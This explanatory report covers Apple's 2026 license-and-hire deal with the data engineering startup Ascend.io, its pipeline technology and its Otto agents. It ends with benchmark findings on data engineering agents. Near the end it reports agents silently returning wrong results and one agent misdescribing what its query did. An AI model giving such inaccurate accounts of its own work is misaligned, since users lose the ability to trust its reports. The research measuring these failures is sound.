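# Apple's 2026 deal with the data engineering startup Ascend.io

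## What was disclosed and who Ascend.io was

In 2026 Apple made a deal with Ascend.io, a California startup whose software helped companies collect, clean and combine their data. The deal came to light on 30 October, when several news sites that cover Apple reported an entry in a public list of acquisitions on the website of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. Apple has to disclose such deals under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. Evans (2026) wrote in *Apple acquires Sean Knapp's Ascend.io* that the public knows about the deal only because of this requirement.

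Under the terms in the entry Evans quotes, Apple may "make employment offers to and hire certain employees" of the startup. Apple also receives a non-exclusive license to the startup's intellectual property, which leaves Ascend.io free to license the same technology to others, and takes ownership of certain patents. The terms do not include a purchase of the company itself.

Most headlines called the deal an acquisition, such as AppleInsider's *AI data handling firm Ascend.io acquired by Apple* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Apple makes deal to acquire company focused on agentic data engineering tech*, relayed a report that 9to5Mac had published the same day. Levytam (2026) used the headline *Apple Acquires AI Data Engineering Startup Ascend.io*, but the summary below it lists only the job offers, the license and the patents. Three days later, the German site MacTechNews also announced a takeover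 in its title, *Apple übernimmt nächstes KI-Startup* ("Apple takes over next AI startup"), but its text more accurately classed the deal as an "acqui-hire", in which the buyer secures rights to a startup's technology and permission to hire its staff without buying the whole company. A plainer name for this is a license-and-hire deal.

The coverage also muddled the startup's name. The Commission's entry lists the company as Ascension Labs, Inc., doing business as Ascend.io, but *Apple buys AI startup that strives to 'make data engineering delightful'* (Chawake, 2026) calls it "Ascend Labs". The North Carolina Secretary of State's business register gives the same legal name as the Commission's entry and lists Delaware as the state of incorporation.

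Neither side has commented on the price of the deal, according to Bergmann (2026) in *Datenanalyse*, who credits AppleInsider with the date, 30 June 2026. The phrase "certain employees" does not specify how many or who, and permission to make offers does not show how many people accepted one. It is also unclear whether the founder, Sean Knapp, will join Apple; Evans imagines him as a good spokesman for the company's work on AI if he does. The entry as quoted does not identify the patents, and Apple has not explained what it wants the technology for.

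### Data engineering in a small case

Ascend.io sold its software to data engineers. Bergmann describes them as specialists who collect large amounts of data inside a company, prepare it and make it available for analysis.

A shop sells over the counter, through its own website and through an online marketplace. Each channel has its own computer system, and the owner wants a single report of the previous day's sales at seven every morning. The till stores amounts in euros. The website stores them in cents and stamps each order with universal time, so a sale in Berlin at half past midnight carries the previous day's date. The marketplace sends a file at about five in the morning, which lists an order twice if the customer has changed it. Before adding up the sales, someone has to fetch the records from all three systems, convert the amounts and dates to one format and remove the duplicates.

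If the shop has software do this every night, it has a data pipeline, a chain of steps that collects data from its sources, transforms it and delivers it where people use it. Data engineering is building, running and repairing these pipelines. Engineers call collecting the data "ingestion", converting and cleaning it "transformation", and being able to see whether each step worked "observability". The shop's pipeline has perhaps eight steps. SiliconANGLE's *Data automation startup Ascend.io raises $31M round led by Tiger Global* (2022) explains that moving data from one system to another in a large company can take dozens, many of which have to run in a fixed order.

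Orchestration means deciding when and in what order the steps run. The simplest method is a timetable, with the marketplace file fetched at 5:15, the records cleaned at 5:30 and the totals added up at 6:00. But if the file doesn't arrive until 5:40, there is nothing to fetch at 5:15. The later steps still run, and the report leaves out a third of the shop's channels. A more careful method starts each step only after the steps it depends on have finished successfully.

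Trouble can also start in a system that the engineer does not control. Suppose the firm that supplies the website's software installs an update that renames the "amount" column to "order_total". The numbers in the column stay the same, but the shop's cleaning step still looks for "amount", which no longer exists.

What happens next depends on how the engineer wrote that step. A strict version stops with an error, and at seven there is no report. A lenient version treats a missing amount as zero, and this is the more harmful case, because every step then finishes and the report arrives on time:

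| Channel | Normal day | After the column changes its name |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Website | €1,800 | €0 |
| Marketplace | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Total in the report | €6,000 | €4,200 |

The owner sees reported sales fall by 30 percent overnight and may order less stock, even though customers bought as much as ever. Once someone suspects an error, the engineer has to trace it back from the total to the website's figure, then to the cleaning step, and finally to the name of one column. Correcting the name takes a minute, but the engineer must then rerun the pipeline for every day since the update and check whether the error affected anything else that read that column, such as a stock forecast.

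Ascend.io proposed to reduce this sort of upkeep. In an interview that SiliconANGLE quotes, Knapp said the greatest potential for automation was in freeing engineers from maintenance and optimization so they could spend more time building.

In its last years the company gave part of that work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by using tools and reading the results. An ordinary alarm in the shop's pipeline could only send a message when website sales are zero. An agent asked to find the cause could query the website's table, read the pipeline's log, compare today's column names with yesterday's and propose a corrected line of code, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Ascend.io advertised agents that did something close to this. *Introducing Agentic Data Engineering* (Peterson, 2025) listed among their jobs flagging "schema drift",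 the engineers' term for changes in the names, types or arrangement of a table's columns.

### From a sublet office to an agent platform

Knapp started Ascend.io in 2015, apparently alone. Red Hat's short profile, *Sean Knapp*, calls him the founder of Ascend.io and a co-founder of his previous company, the video platform Ooyala, which grew to 500 employees before selling for more than $400 million. The startup directory Employbl, a weaker source, lists no other founder of Ascend.io.

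The company stayed out of public view for four years. After its first funding round in 2015, eight employees moved into a spare office they sublet, and a couple of outside developers tested the product, according to Business Insider. Knapp told the outlet that existing big-data tools were "insanely powerful" but hard to use, like a Formula One car driven by someone who isn't a racing driver.

Ascend.io announced itself publicly in July 2019, having raised $19 million. Business Insider reported that $15 million of this came from its Series A, the first large round of venture capital, which leaves about $4 million from earlier funding. The venture capital firm Accel led the Series A, which Knapp said he closed in three weeks. His presentation included a slide made for Accel that showed the data companies it already owned stakes in as possible customers or partners for Ascend.io.

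The Series B followed in April 2022. In its announcement, *Ascend.io Secures $31 Million in Funding with Series B* (2022), the company reported four times as many users as a year before and seven times the revenue. It gave no absolute figures, so the multiples do not show how large the business was.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Series A, from 2015 | about $4 million, by subtraction | not known | Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners |
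| Series A, public in 2019 | $15 million | Accel | Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed Venture Partners, 8VC |
| Series B, April 2022 | $31 million | Tiger Global | Shasta Ventures, Accel |

The rounds add up to $50 million, which matches Employbl's total. The price of Apple's deal is unknown, so it is unclear whether these investors got their money back.

Over the same years the company sold its technology under a series of names:

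- The Autonomous Dataflow Service of 2019 built and ran pipelines with, the company promised, 85 percent less code and a "zero maintenance burden", as VentureBeat's *Ascend exits stealth with 19 million to create automated intelligent dataflows* reported.
- The Unified Data Engineering Platform let teams set up their own pipelines, which would adapt to changes in data and code.
- The Data Automation Cloud, the product at the time of the Series B, put every stage from ingestion to observability into one system.
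- Agentic Data Engineering, from May 2025, added AI agents to a rebuilt version of that system.
- DataOps Agents, from July 2025, took on operational chores such as responding to incidents and reviewing code, according to Ascend.io's *Ascend.io Introduces Industry-First DataOps Agents, Automating Data Pipeline Operations with AI* (2025).
- Custom Agents, from September 2025, allowed customers to write agents of their own as simple text files, as described in TechIntelPro's *Ascend.io Launches Custom Agents for AI Data Engineering* (2025).

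The launch of May 2025 was the largest of these changes. Peterson wrote on the company's blog that it took more than a year of work, beginning with a complete redesign of the platform. The company called the result agentic data engineering, meaning data engineering in which AI agents do part of the building, monitoring and repair. In the next day's press release, *Ascend.io Launches Agentic Data Engineering to Accelerate Development and Free Up Engineers*, Carvajal (2025) aimed the product at companies that use one application to pull in data, another to clean it and a third to schedule the work. Carvajal named the toy maker Mattel, the publisher News Corp and the health insurer UnitedHealth Group as customers, but did not specify how much of their data passed through Ascend.io or whether they used the new agents.

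Users interacted with the agents partly through an assistant named Otto. Sellers misspells the name as "Auto", but it is spelled correctly in the captions of Journal of Cyber Policy's *Ascend.io Launches Agentic Data Engineering to Accelerate Development and Free Up Engineers*, a repost of the press release.

If AppleInsider's date is right, Apple made its deal thirteen months after this launch. Ascend.io kept promoting the agents in the meantime. Evans found winning entries from a 2026 hackathon on its LinkedIn page.

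### The closing notice

By the time news sites reported the deal, Ascend.io had replaced the sales pitch on its website with a notice that it was "winding down operations as we prepare for our next great adventure". The company did not explain what the adventure was or where some of its staff and patents might be going, and Bergmann points out that the site does not mention Apple.

Most of the notice is about the company's history. Ascend.io describes spending ten years on a mission to "Make Data Engineering Delightful" and lists its achievements roughly in the order of its products. These begin with the declarative pipeline, in which the user specifies what the data should be and the software works out which steps to run, followed by the unified platform, an automation technology called DataAware, and agents. The company claims that it was the first in its industry with declarative pipelines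 and that it pioneered agentic data engineering. Sellers and Evans both reprinted these claims without comment.

MacTechNews took the notice to mean that Ascend.io had already ceased operations, but the notice refers only to winding down. That means ending a company's operations in an orderly way, which takes time and does not always end in legal dissolution. North Carolina's register gives the company's status as "Revoked", but it lists Ascend.io as a foreign corporation, meaning one from outside the state. The status therefore concerns the company's registration in North Carolina, while its legal existence depends on its status in Delaware.

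## How Ascend.io automated data pipelines

Ascend.io's closing notice lists declarative pipelines first among the company's achievements. An engineer writing a declarative pipeline describes only the result, whereas an imperative pipeline requires the engineer to write out the steps, which a timer usually starts. In the conference talk *Intelligent Orchestration*, Knapp (2019) described this as the difference between "what" and "how".

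Suppose the shop wants a table of each day's sales per channel. A simplified imperative version could look like this:

```
every day at 05:45:
    day    = yesterday
    orders = rows of clean_orders where order_date = day
    totals = sum of amount in orders, per channel
    delete rows of daily_sales where order_date = day
    add totals to daily_sales
```

The declarative version is one query in SQL, the standard language of databases:

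```
daily_sales is:
    SELECT order_date, channel, SUM(amount) AS sales
    FROM clean_orders
    GROUP BY order_date, channel
```

The script and the query produce the same figures unless data from earlier days changes. Suppose the marketplace sends a corrected file for Tuesday on Friday. The script processes only the previous day, which is now Thursday, so Tuesday's total stays wrong until an engineer notices and reruns that day. The query defines the total for every day, so once Tuesday's orders change, software can detect that Tuesday's row no longer matches its definition and repair it.

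Knapp argued for this approach by comparing pipelines to databases. Someone who queries a database writes a few lines, and the database engine plans how to execute them. Knapp argued that pipeline engineers were writing such plans by hand for every stage of every pipeline. The slides list a dozen tasks this involves, including watching for new data, working out what depends on it, recovering from errors and deleting old files. They also include an unsourced figure that pipelines account for 90 percent of the time and code in data work.

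The slides list some drawbacks of declarative systems: they suit only the work their designers had in mind, they are hard to tune by hand, and users need special annotations to override the automatic behavior. Knapp credited databases, the web library React and the server management system Kubernetes as models for the approach. *Koji* (Maymounkov, 2019) also described a declarative system for data workflows that would reuse earlier computations and recover from failures without losing progress. The company's claim to have been first with declarative pipelines is therefore hard to judge, since it depends on what counts as a declarative pipeline and on whether a design is enough or only a product counts.

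### Fingerprints for code and data

A simple system could keep the sales table correct by recomputing all of it every night, so a declarative query alone does not save any work. To recompute only Tuesday's figures, the software needs a record of what went into them. Ascend.io called its method for keeping and using such records DataAware.

The method divides each dataset into partitions, which are groups of records such as one day's orders or the contents of one file. It gives each partition a fingerprint, a short string that a hash function computes from the data. The same data always produces the same string, and changing a single digit produces a different one. Ascend.io used the SHA ("secure hash algorithm") family of hash functions. According to the company's page *The Control Plane*, the software also fingerprinted all code that users supplied.

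Knapp's slides give the formula that ties the two together. They call the result a P-SHA, for "partition-level SHA":

```
source partition:      P = hash(data)
every later partition: P = hash(code of the step, P of each input partition)
```

In the shop, the P-SHA of Tuesday's cleaned orders comes from the cleaning code and the P-SHA of Tuesday's raw orders. The P-SHA of Tuesday's total comes from the totals query and the P-SHA of the cleaned orders. The last P-SHA therefore depends on all the code and source data before it. If one amount in Tuesday's file changes, every P-SHA for Tuesday changes, but Wednesday's stay the same. If the cleaning code changes, the P-SHAs from the cleaning step onward change for every day.

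This lets the software look for outdated results without reading them. It uses the current code and the source fingerprints to calculate which P-SHAs should exist. It compares this list with the P-SHAs in storage, queues a job for each missing one, and saves the new P-SHA once the job succeeds. If the software cannot retrieve a stored partition, it deletes that partition's P-SHA, so the partition counts as missing and gets rebuilt.

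For each partition, the software stored the P-SHA along with an identifier, a fingerprint of the data, a statistical profile of the data and figures on the job that produced it. In 2019 it kept these records in a small file beside the data. Knapp's stated target was a billion partitions, too many to check one at a time, so the system arranged the fingerprints in a tree with a combined fingerprint at each branch. If the combined fingerprint for a month matched, for example, the system did not need to check the individual days.

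Two of the company's patents cover parts of this design. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2019* lists Knapp among the inventors of "Datapath graph with update detection using fingerprints", granted in November 2019. *Datapath graphs with operations performed using dimensions* (Parkes, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) describes splitting an operation into smaller ones along a dimension and recording which of that dimension's values each fragment of data contains. If the dimension is the date, these records would show which fragments a job for Tuesday has to read. These details do not show whether either patent is among those that went to Apple.

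The P-SHA's weakness is that it changes whenever an input changes, even if the result doesn't. Suppose the marketplace resends Tuesday's file with one order listed three times instead of twice. The cleaning step removes the duplicates and produces the same rows as before, but the P-SHA is new, so every later step runs again unnecessarily. To fix this, Ascend.io announced the D-SHA, or "data SHA", in the blog post *D-SHAs* (March 2022). A D-SHA is a fingerprint of a step's actual output. If it matches the previous one, the later steps don't run.

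To calculate a D-SHA, Ascend.io's engineers computed a number for each row and added the numbers up. Three rows with the numbers 5, 9 and 5 give 19 in any order. This matters because an engine that spreads work over many machines returns rows in no fixed order, and hashing them as they arrive would make unchanged data look changed. The "exclusive or", another common way of combining numbers, also ignores order, but two identical rows cancel each other out, so the result here would be 9, as if both 5s were absent.

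The company's documentation, also titled *D-SHAs*, gives an example with five partitions. When a step reprocesses its data and only the second and fifth partitions change, the next step recomputes just those two. The feature was available only to customers whose pipelines ran on Spark, an open-source engine for processing data on many machines at once.

### What a change costs

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Ascend.io. The shop keeps a year of orders in 365 daily partitions, and its pipeline now has four steps: read the orders, clean them, total them by channel and write a line of the report. If running one step on one day's orders counts as one task, building everything from scratch takes 4 × 365 = 1,460 tasks.

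| What changes | Tasks to run | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reruns | 1,460 | 4 steps × 365 days |
| One day's source data | 4 | 4 steps × 1 day |
| The same, but cleaning gives identical rows (with D-SHAs) | 2 | steps one and two × 1 day |
| One day's source data, and step four is a seven-day average | 10 | 3 steps × 1 day + 7 averages |
| The code of step three | 730 | steps three and four × 365 days |

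The seven-day average needs more tasks because a correction to Tuesday's data changes the averages for Tuesday and each of the next six days. Only corrections to the last six days of the year need fewer tasks, because some of the later averages do not exist yet.

Ascend.io's software fit this case less well. *Transform Partitioning*, a page from the documentation for its older platform, describes three strategies. "Mapping" turns each input partition into one output partition, "timestamp" groups records by a unit of time such as a day, and "full reduction" combines everything into a single output. None uses a sliding seven-day window. Full reduction would compute the averages in one task, cutting the total from ten tasks to four, but that task would read the whole year.

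The number of tasks can therefore be a misleading measure of the amount of work. In an example from *Data Partitioning*, a dataset has 500 partitions and 5 million records, and a new file adds 10,000 more. Full reduction processes all 5,010,000 records, while mapping processes only the new 10,000. According to the same page, a very large number of small tasks can also be slower than one large task.

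Joining two datasets could also undo much of the saving. If step three looked up each product's category in a separate product list, correcting one product would by default rerun step three for all 365 days, because Ascend.io treated every input after the first as one unit. Step four would then rerun too, for 730 tasks in all. An engineer could avoid this by specifying which parts of the second dataset belonged to which parts of the first, but that meant writing some of the "how" back into the pipeline.

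The method's savings depend on what the shop did before. An owner who used to rebuild everything after each correction now runs four tasks instead of 1,460. A careful engineer who reran Tuesday by hand already needed only four tasks, and mainly saves the effort of finding out that Tuesday changed and what depends on it. The company's productivity figures do not separate these cases, and its slogan that customers deliver pipelines "10x faster", which appears on the page with the D-SHA announcement, has no stated baseline.

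### Where the computation ran

In his talk, Knapp divided the system into three layers. Users wrote the logic, a "control plane" compared fingerprints and created the jobs, and a "data plane" ran them. In 2019 the data plane was Ascend.io's own installation of Spark, which could run on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud.

The company later moved most of the computation to its customers' data warehouses, which are large databases built for analysis. *Concepts*, from the documentation for the platform's last version, lists BigQuery, Databricks, MotherDuck and Snowflake. Ascend.io sent queries to the warehouse and tracked the metadata, dependencies and state of each pipeline.

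Python code was a partial exception. According to *Where is my Python code run?*, it started on Ascend.io's own machines, which normally passed heavy work to the warehouse. Some commands instead pulled the data out of the warehouse, which could crash the job because a file can take up ten times its size in memory. Moving a terabyte out of BigQuery to another cloud could also cost about $20 to $82 in transfer fees. Ascend.io supplied all the computing power only for customers who used DuckLake, a setup that keeps data in ordinary cloud storage and processes it with the small database engine DuckDB.

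The last version, Gen3, was a complete rebuild. Its release notes, *What's new* (2025), report 70 percent lower infrastructure costs than the previous platform, with data ingestion four times as fast and pipeline runs twice as fast. These are Ascend.io's own figures, and they don't compare Gen3 with competitors.

In Gen3, users chose how much of the automation to apply to each step. The documentation page *Transform* describes three types:

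- A basic transform rebuilds its whole output on every run.
- An incremental transform processes only records with a later timestamp than the newest one it already has.
- A smart transform tracks partitions and responds to changes in both data and code.

Only the third type works like the example above. The older platform ran continuously and reacted when new data arrived, while Gen3 started pipelines on a schedule or in response to an event. A timer could start the shop's pipeline, and Gen3 then used the stored metadata to determine how much of it had to run.

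### Changes that fingerprints miss

*The Control Plane* says the software passes on changes "with 100% reliability". At best, this is true only of changes that alter a fingerprint, and some important changes don't alter one.

The P-SHA formula assumes that code is deterministic, meaning that the same code and input always give the same result. dbt Labs, the company behind the pipeline tool dbt, distinguishes deterministic functions from "stable" ones, which give the same result throughout one query but may give a different result in the next, and from non-deterministic ones, such as random number generators. One of Knapp's slides uses the current time, a stable function, in a query that counts clicks over the last 30 days. The correct answer changes at midnight even if the query and the data stay the same, but the formula has no term for the date.

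Calls to outside services raise the same problem. If the shop also sold in Swiss francs, its cleaning step might get the exchange rate from a bank's website. This would be a normal use of the product, since *Transform* recommends Python for steps that call external services. If the bank later revised Tuesday's rate, Tuesday's orders and the cleaning code would stay the same, and so would the P-SHA. The old total would remain in the table, and the software would treat it as up to date. A D-SHA would not help, because the software only calculates one after a step has run.

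The engineer can fix this by importing the exchange rates as a separate dataset with its own fingerprints. A revised rate then triggers a new computation, but because the rates are now a second input, that computation covers the whole year by default.

Fingerprints can also change without good reason. If a step adds a column with the time of processing, its output differs on every run and its D-SHA never matches. Tidying up the code of step three may change its fingerprint but not its results. The shop then reruns 730 tasks, or 365 if D-SHAs stop the change from spreading past step three. The Gen3 release notes list a feature for this, "semantic partition protection", which was meant to preserve results when code changes.

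Some types of step handle deleted records better than others. *Replication Strategies for Blob Store* explains that when a whole file disappeared from cloud storage, the older platform removed its data too, unless the customer had chosen to keep deleted files. If one order disappears from a file, the fingerprint of the file's contents changes and the day gets recomputed. An incremental transform looks only for newer timestamps, so it doesn't detect a deleted order, which no longer has a timestamp. The guide *Create an Incremental SQL Transform* describes how each run then "upserts" its results, updating existing rows and inserting new ones. This process doesn't remove rows, so if the website deletes a canceled order, the sale stays in the shop's total.

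Late records can go missing in a similar way. The sample code in *Transform* uses a filter that keeps only rows newer than the latest one in the output. If a marketplace order from eleven o'clock arrives after the till's noon orders are in the table, the filter drops it. A smart transform would detect that the day's partition had changed.

The software can miss some changes because of how it checks the source. According to *Read Connector Partitioning*, it gets a list of the objects at the source and compares their fingerprints with the previous ones. The list was automatic for files in cloud storage, but customers had to design the partitions for databases and other services, and a poor design can leave changes out. The sample code in *Smart Python Read* identifies each file only by its name, so a file overwritten under the same name would look unchanged. The fingerprint may also come from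 a file's metadata instead of its contents, as *Delta Lake Read Connector Partitioning Strategy* describes for data in the Delta Lake format.

The renamed column in the shop's website data is a different problem, because the software could detect the change and still produce a wrong report. The new files have new fingerprints, so the cleaning step runs. If that step is strict, it fails, and Ascend.io's software pauses until someone corrects the code, then resumes where it stopped. If the step is lenient, the software passes €0 on to every later table. Once an engineer has corrected the name, the software can find and recompute everything that depended on it, which was the slow part of the repair. A person, or later one of the company's AI agents, still had to work out that the name was wrong.

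### Other pipeline tools

With Airflow, a widely used open-source tool, engineers write tasks in Python and specify their order. Knapp, a competitor, grouped Airflow with other orchestration tools in his 2019 slides and described the existing approach as imperative code controlled by a scheduler. The slides do not show how much change detection engineers built into their own Airflow tasks.

dbt is closer to the declarative approach, since its users define each table with a query. To avoid rebuilding a large table every time, they can make it "incremental". The first run then processes all the data, and later runs apply a filter that the engineer has written. Ascend.io's incremental transforms use almost the same notation, down to a condition named `is_incremental`. They also share the limitation that the engineer's filter determines which changes count.

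Dagster, another orchestration tool, can divide tables into partitions and run dbt on only some of them. In an example from its documentation, Dagster gives dbt a start date and an end date, and dbt processes the days in between. This makes it easy to rerun Tuesday in the shop's pipeline. The dates determine what runs in that example, whereas a smart transform in Ascend.io would select Tuesday because its data had changed.

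The warehouse companies were also automating this work. Snowflake has "dynamic tables", which users define with a query and Snowflake keeps up to date. Snowflake's *Dynamic tables* (2025) announced support in May 2025 for filters that use the current date or time, so tables with these filters can refresh without a full rebuild. That addresses the difficulty with Knapp's 30-day query. *Enzyme Demo*, by Chen, Yadav and colleagues at Databricks, presents an engine that also handles time filters and works out how a change in the input alters the result. If one order rises by €5, an engine of this kind can add €5 to the day's total, whereas Ascend.io's method would recalculate the whole day's total. Both companies ran warehouses that Ascend.io's pipelines used, so some of its customers could get part of this automation from a supplier they already had.

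## What agentic data engineering means and how well it works

Change detection doesn't help if a step's code is wrong. In agentic data engineering, AI agents help find and correct such mistakes, and also help build and monitor pipelines. Vendors use similar language for simpler products, but a few tests help distinguish the two.

Rule-based automation also reacts when a pipeline fails. The shop's software could send an email after every failed run, or try again ten minutes later. In *Introducing Custom Agents*, Peterson dismissed such tools as "fancy if-then statements" because they respond the same way whatever the situation. One way to tell a rule from an agent is to cause two failures that set off the same alarm, such as a renamed column and an expired password. A rule responds to both in the same way, while an agent investigates first and should propose a code change for the renamed column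 and ask for a new password for the expired one. By this test, Ascend.io's fingerprint comparison is a rule, however elaborate.

In this report, software counts as an agent if it can run its own code, read the result and try again. A chat assistant may suggest the same correction as an agent, but the engineer has to paste the code into the pipeline, run it and copy the error message back into the chat.

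Some agents pass both tests and still do no data engineering, because they only answer questions about finished data. To find out how much the website sold on Tuesday, for example, such an agent writes a database query or uses a "semantic layer", a set of agreed definitions for terms like revenue. Ganz and Perigaud, in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, describe these as the two main ways to get answers from data with language models. A data engineering task produces a pipeline rather than an answer. The pipeline runs every night, so a mistake in it repeats and reaches people who never dealt with the agent.

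### Otto

Ascend.io's assistant, Otto, could make suggestions or act on its own. According to the documentation page *Otto*, it could complete a line of code when the engineer pressed the Tab key, or explain an error message. In "agent mode" it saved files and kept working until it finished the task, without asking for approval of each action.

Otto ran on other companies' language models. In *Hands on Lab* (2025), a recorded training session, the presenter Shifra Williams had participants switch from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had worked best in rehearsals. Ascend.io built the software around the model, so that software was what it could license to Apple.

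Part of that software controlled when an agent started. *Automate your Flows* lists five events that could trigger an action: the start, success or failure of a whole pipeline, and the success or failure of a single step. A timer or the customer's own Python code could also trigger one. The action could be an ordinary one, such as sending an email, or running Otto with written instructions.

Another part gathered information for the model. As *Otto prompts* explains, the software combined the company's standing instructions, rules about the topic at hand, and the user's request with relevant files and settings. The rules could be long. Williams showed one about automations that ran to 365 lines. Peterson, in *DataOps Agents*, lists what else an agent could look up:

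- the pipeline's code and its history in Git, a system that records who changed which line and when
- the columns, size and quality measurements of each table
- logs of earlier runs, past incidents and the computing power they used
- lineage, meaning which tables feed which others

Otto could also run pipelines and edit files. It connected to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to other software. *Configure MCP servers* names the messaging service Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub, and the monitoring tools Grafana and PagerDuty. Customers who wrote their own agents could limit which tools and connections an agent used and how many turns it took, according to *Custom Otto agents*.

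The main safeguard was a division between workspaces, where engineers and agents wrote and tested code, and deployments, where the live pipelines ran. Agents could only read and send notifications in a live deployment. New code reached a deployment when someone merged it into the official version. Williams said this made it impossible for an agent to break production data, but that is true only of direct changes. Faulty code from an agent can still do damage after a person approves it. Git can restore the old code, but Peterson concedes that data is hard to roll back once other systems have used it.

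Knapp made a bolder claim on the website Product Hunt, where he wrote that Otto "actually fixes things autonomously when he's confident". Under the permissions Peterson describes, a fix could not go beyond a workspace or a draft without human approval.

It is also unclear how finished the unattended version was. In July 2025, *Ascend.io Introduces Industry-First DataOps Agents, Automating Data Pipeline Operations with AI* announced that the agents were generally available. But the undated documentation page *Otto Automations* says the feature that starts Otto after an event is a preview, and warns customers not to rely on it for production work.

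### One repair from start to finish

Suppose the shop runs its pipeline on Ascend.io and the website renames its "amount" column to "order_total". The strict cleaning step stops with an error at 5:30. The failure triggers Otto with instructions like those in the sample file in *Otto prompts*. Otto has to find out what broke, how long it has been broken, who broke it and how to fix it, then post the findings to Slack without asking anyone for clarification.

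The error message names the missing column. The run history shows that the step worked yesterday, and the Git history shows that nobody at the shop has changed the code since, so the cause is probably in the incoming data. Otto compares the website's columns with the earlier record and finds one missing and one new. It drafts a fix that changes a single name and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before it takes effect.

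Peterson describes a similar scenario on a company blog. A marketing team adds a column without telling anyone, and a pipeline fails at three in the morning. Within 60 seconds, the agent posts the cause to Slack with a draft fix based on a similar incident a month before. Peterson gives no figures on how often real repairs went this way.

The shop's engineer still has to decide whether the draft is right. "order_total" may be the old amount under a new name, or it may include shipping costs, which the old column left out. The pipeline would run without an error either way. So the engineer tests the draft in a workspace, on data separate from the live tables, by recalculating the figures for a day before the change. If the website's total matches the €1,800 the shop reported at the time, the engineer merges the correction and reruns the live pipeline.

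A small example from the training session shows why this approval matters. A code review agent built on Otto tidied up a badly written query and added data quality tests. Jenny Hurn, Ascend.io's chief of staff, noticed that such tests do not work on that type of step. Williams rejected the tests, accepted the other changes, ran the step and merged it into production.

If the cleaning step is lenient, Otto might never start the repair, because the run wouldn't fail. The sample file in *Otto Automations* also starts Otto after successful runs, but if the previous run succeeded too, its instructions are to send "a funny message congratulating the team". The shop would then get that message even though its report was €1,800 short.

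### Benchmark results

Researchers measure data engineering agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known correct results. None of the benchmarks here tested Otto, but they show what agents built on similar models could do.

Each of the 100 tasks in the benchmark ELT-Bench requires an agent to load data from several sources into a warehouse and transform it into specified tables. There are 203 tables in all. In the first tests, which Jin, Zhu and Kang reported in *ELT-Bench*, the best agent produced 11.3 percent of the tables correctly. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, partly because the models were older and partly because the benchmark had errors.

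*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes by changing only the language model in SWE-Agent, a general coding agent that had originally scored far below the best agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 3.5, SWE-Agent loaded all the data in 96 percent of tasks, up from 37 percent, and produced 46 correct tables, up from 2.

They then examined the 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables that the benchmark marked wrong. In 83 percent of these tasks, the benchmark itself caused at least one of the errors. Some grading scripts rejected a correct value because of its format, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and 30 columns had expected answers that nobody could derive from the data. After they fixed the scripts and removed those columns, the same agent got 66 of 203 tables right, or 33 percent. The agent's own mistakes still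 accounted for two thirds of the mismatched columns. The grading is also strict, since one wrong column fails a whole table.

Other benchmarks cover related work. Spider 2.0 tests single queries against large company databases, which is closer to answering questions than to building pipelines. ADE-bench, which the data analyst Benn Stancil created with dbt Labs, sets tasks inside realistic dbt projects. *Introducing ADE-bench* (Chubb, 2026) reported large differences between models and configurations. *DinoAI v3.0* (Mitra, 2026) reported that by April 2026 an agent from the software company Paradime had solved 38 of ADE-bench's 43 tasks, though Paradime was testing its own product.

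The broadest of these tests is *DataClawEval* by Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They built 100 tasks from code that professional data engineers had written for production, covering five processing engines and both nightly and continuous pipelines. The original requests and data were not available, so a language model reconstructed them. Experts then added mistakes to the correct solutions to make sure the grading scripts detected them.

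All 16 models ran in the same general agent software. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 came first with 74.9 points out of 100, and the weakest model scored 60.3. In most tasks, 70 percent of the score was for the resulting data and the rest for good working habits, such as checking the output, so 74.9 points does not mean the agent solved three quarters of the tasks. Scores also varied by engine, with a best of 88.8 on MySQL, a common database, and 69.8 on the more specialized HiveSQL. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores are better read as a minimum for late 2026.

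### Wrong numbers without an error message

These agents typically fail in the same way as the lenient cleaning step, with a pipeline that runs but delivers wrong numbers. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives typical examples: a query that groups records by the wrong key, a calculation that lacks a required filter, and an explanation that says trial accounts were excluded when the query included them.

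*Fail Loudly* (2026) counted such errors in 580 runs that scored zero when DS-STAR, a data analysis agent, was tested on KramaBench and two other benchmarks. In 405 of them (70 percent), the agent returned a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem, even though it repeatedly checked its own work. The count covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent was wrong overall. The tasks were also analyses rather than pipelines, which have to keep giving correct results as new data arrives.

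*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tested that ability directly. Eleven models each wrote five pipelines for each of 40 tasks. They had up to three attempts to pass an ordinary test, which ran the pipeline once on a fixed set of data. Kothari then ran the finished pipelines with the same records arriving late, twice, out of order or after a crash. A pipeline passed only if its final table matched the result calculated from the complete data.

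Depending on the model, 86 to 100 percent of pipelines passed the single run. Among those that passed, the share that later gave wrong results without raising an error ranged from 7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 79 percent for Mistral's Codestral. It was 17 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 48 percent for its smaller Sonnet 5.

Duplicates caused much of the trouble. In one case, the agent's code compared each new sale with the sales already in the table, but not with the others in the same delivery. When a delivery contained the same sale twice, the code added both copies, and the pipeline reported revenue of 675 instead of 425, 59 percent too much. The repeated orders in the shop's marketplace file could cause the same error.

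Some of the failures occurred because Kothari's prompts did not mention duplicates or late data, just as a manager asking for a sales report usually wouldn't. When Kothari added a one-paragraph warning, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had no silent failures, although with only 40 tasks the true rate could still be as high as 7.5 percent. For Sonnet 5, the warning cut silent failures from 48 to 11 percent but raised crashes from 9 to 37 percent. A crash would still be better for the shop's owner than a false report, and the crashes increased because Sonnet 5 had added constraints that reject duplicate rows by stopping the pipeline.

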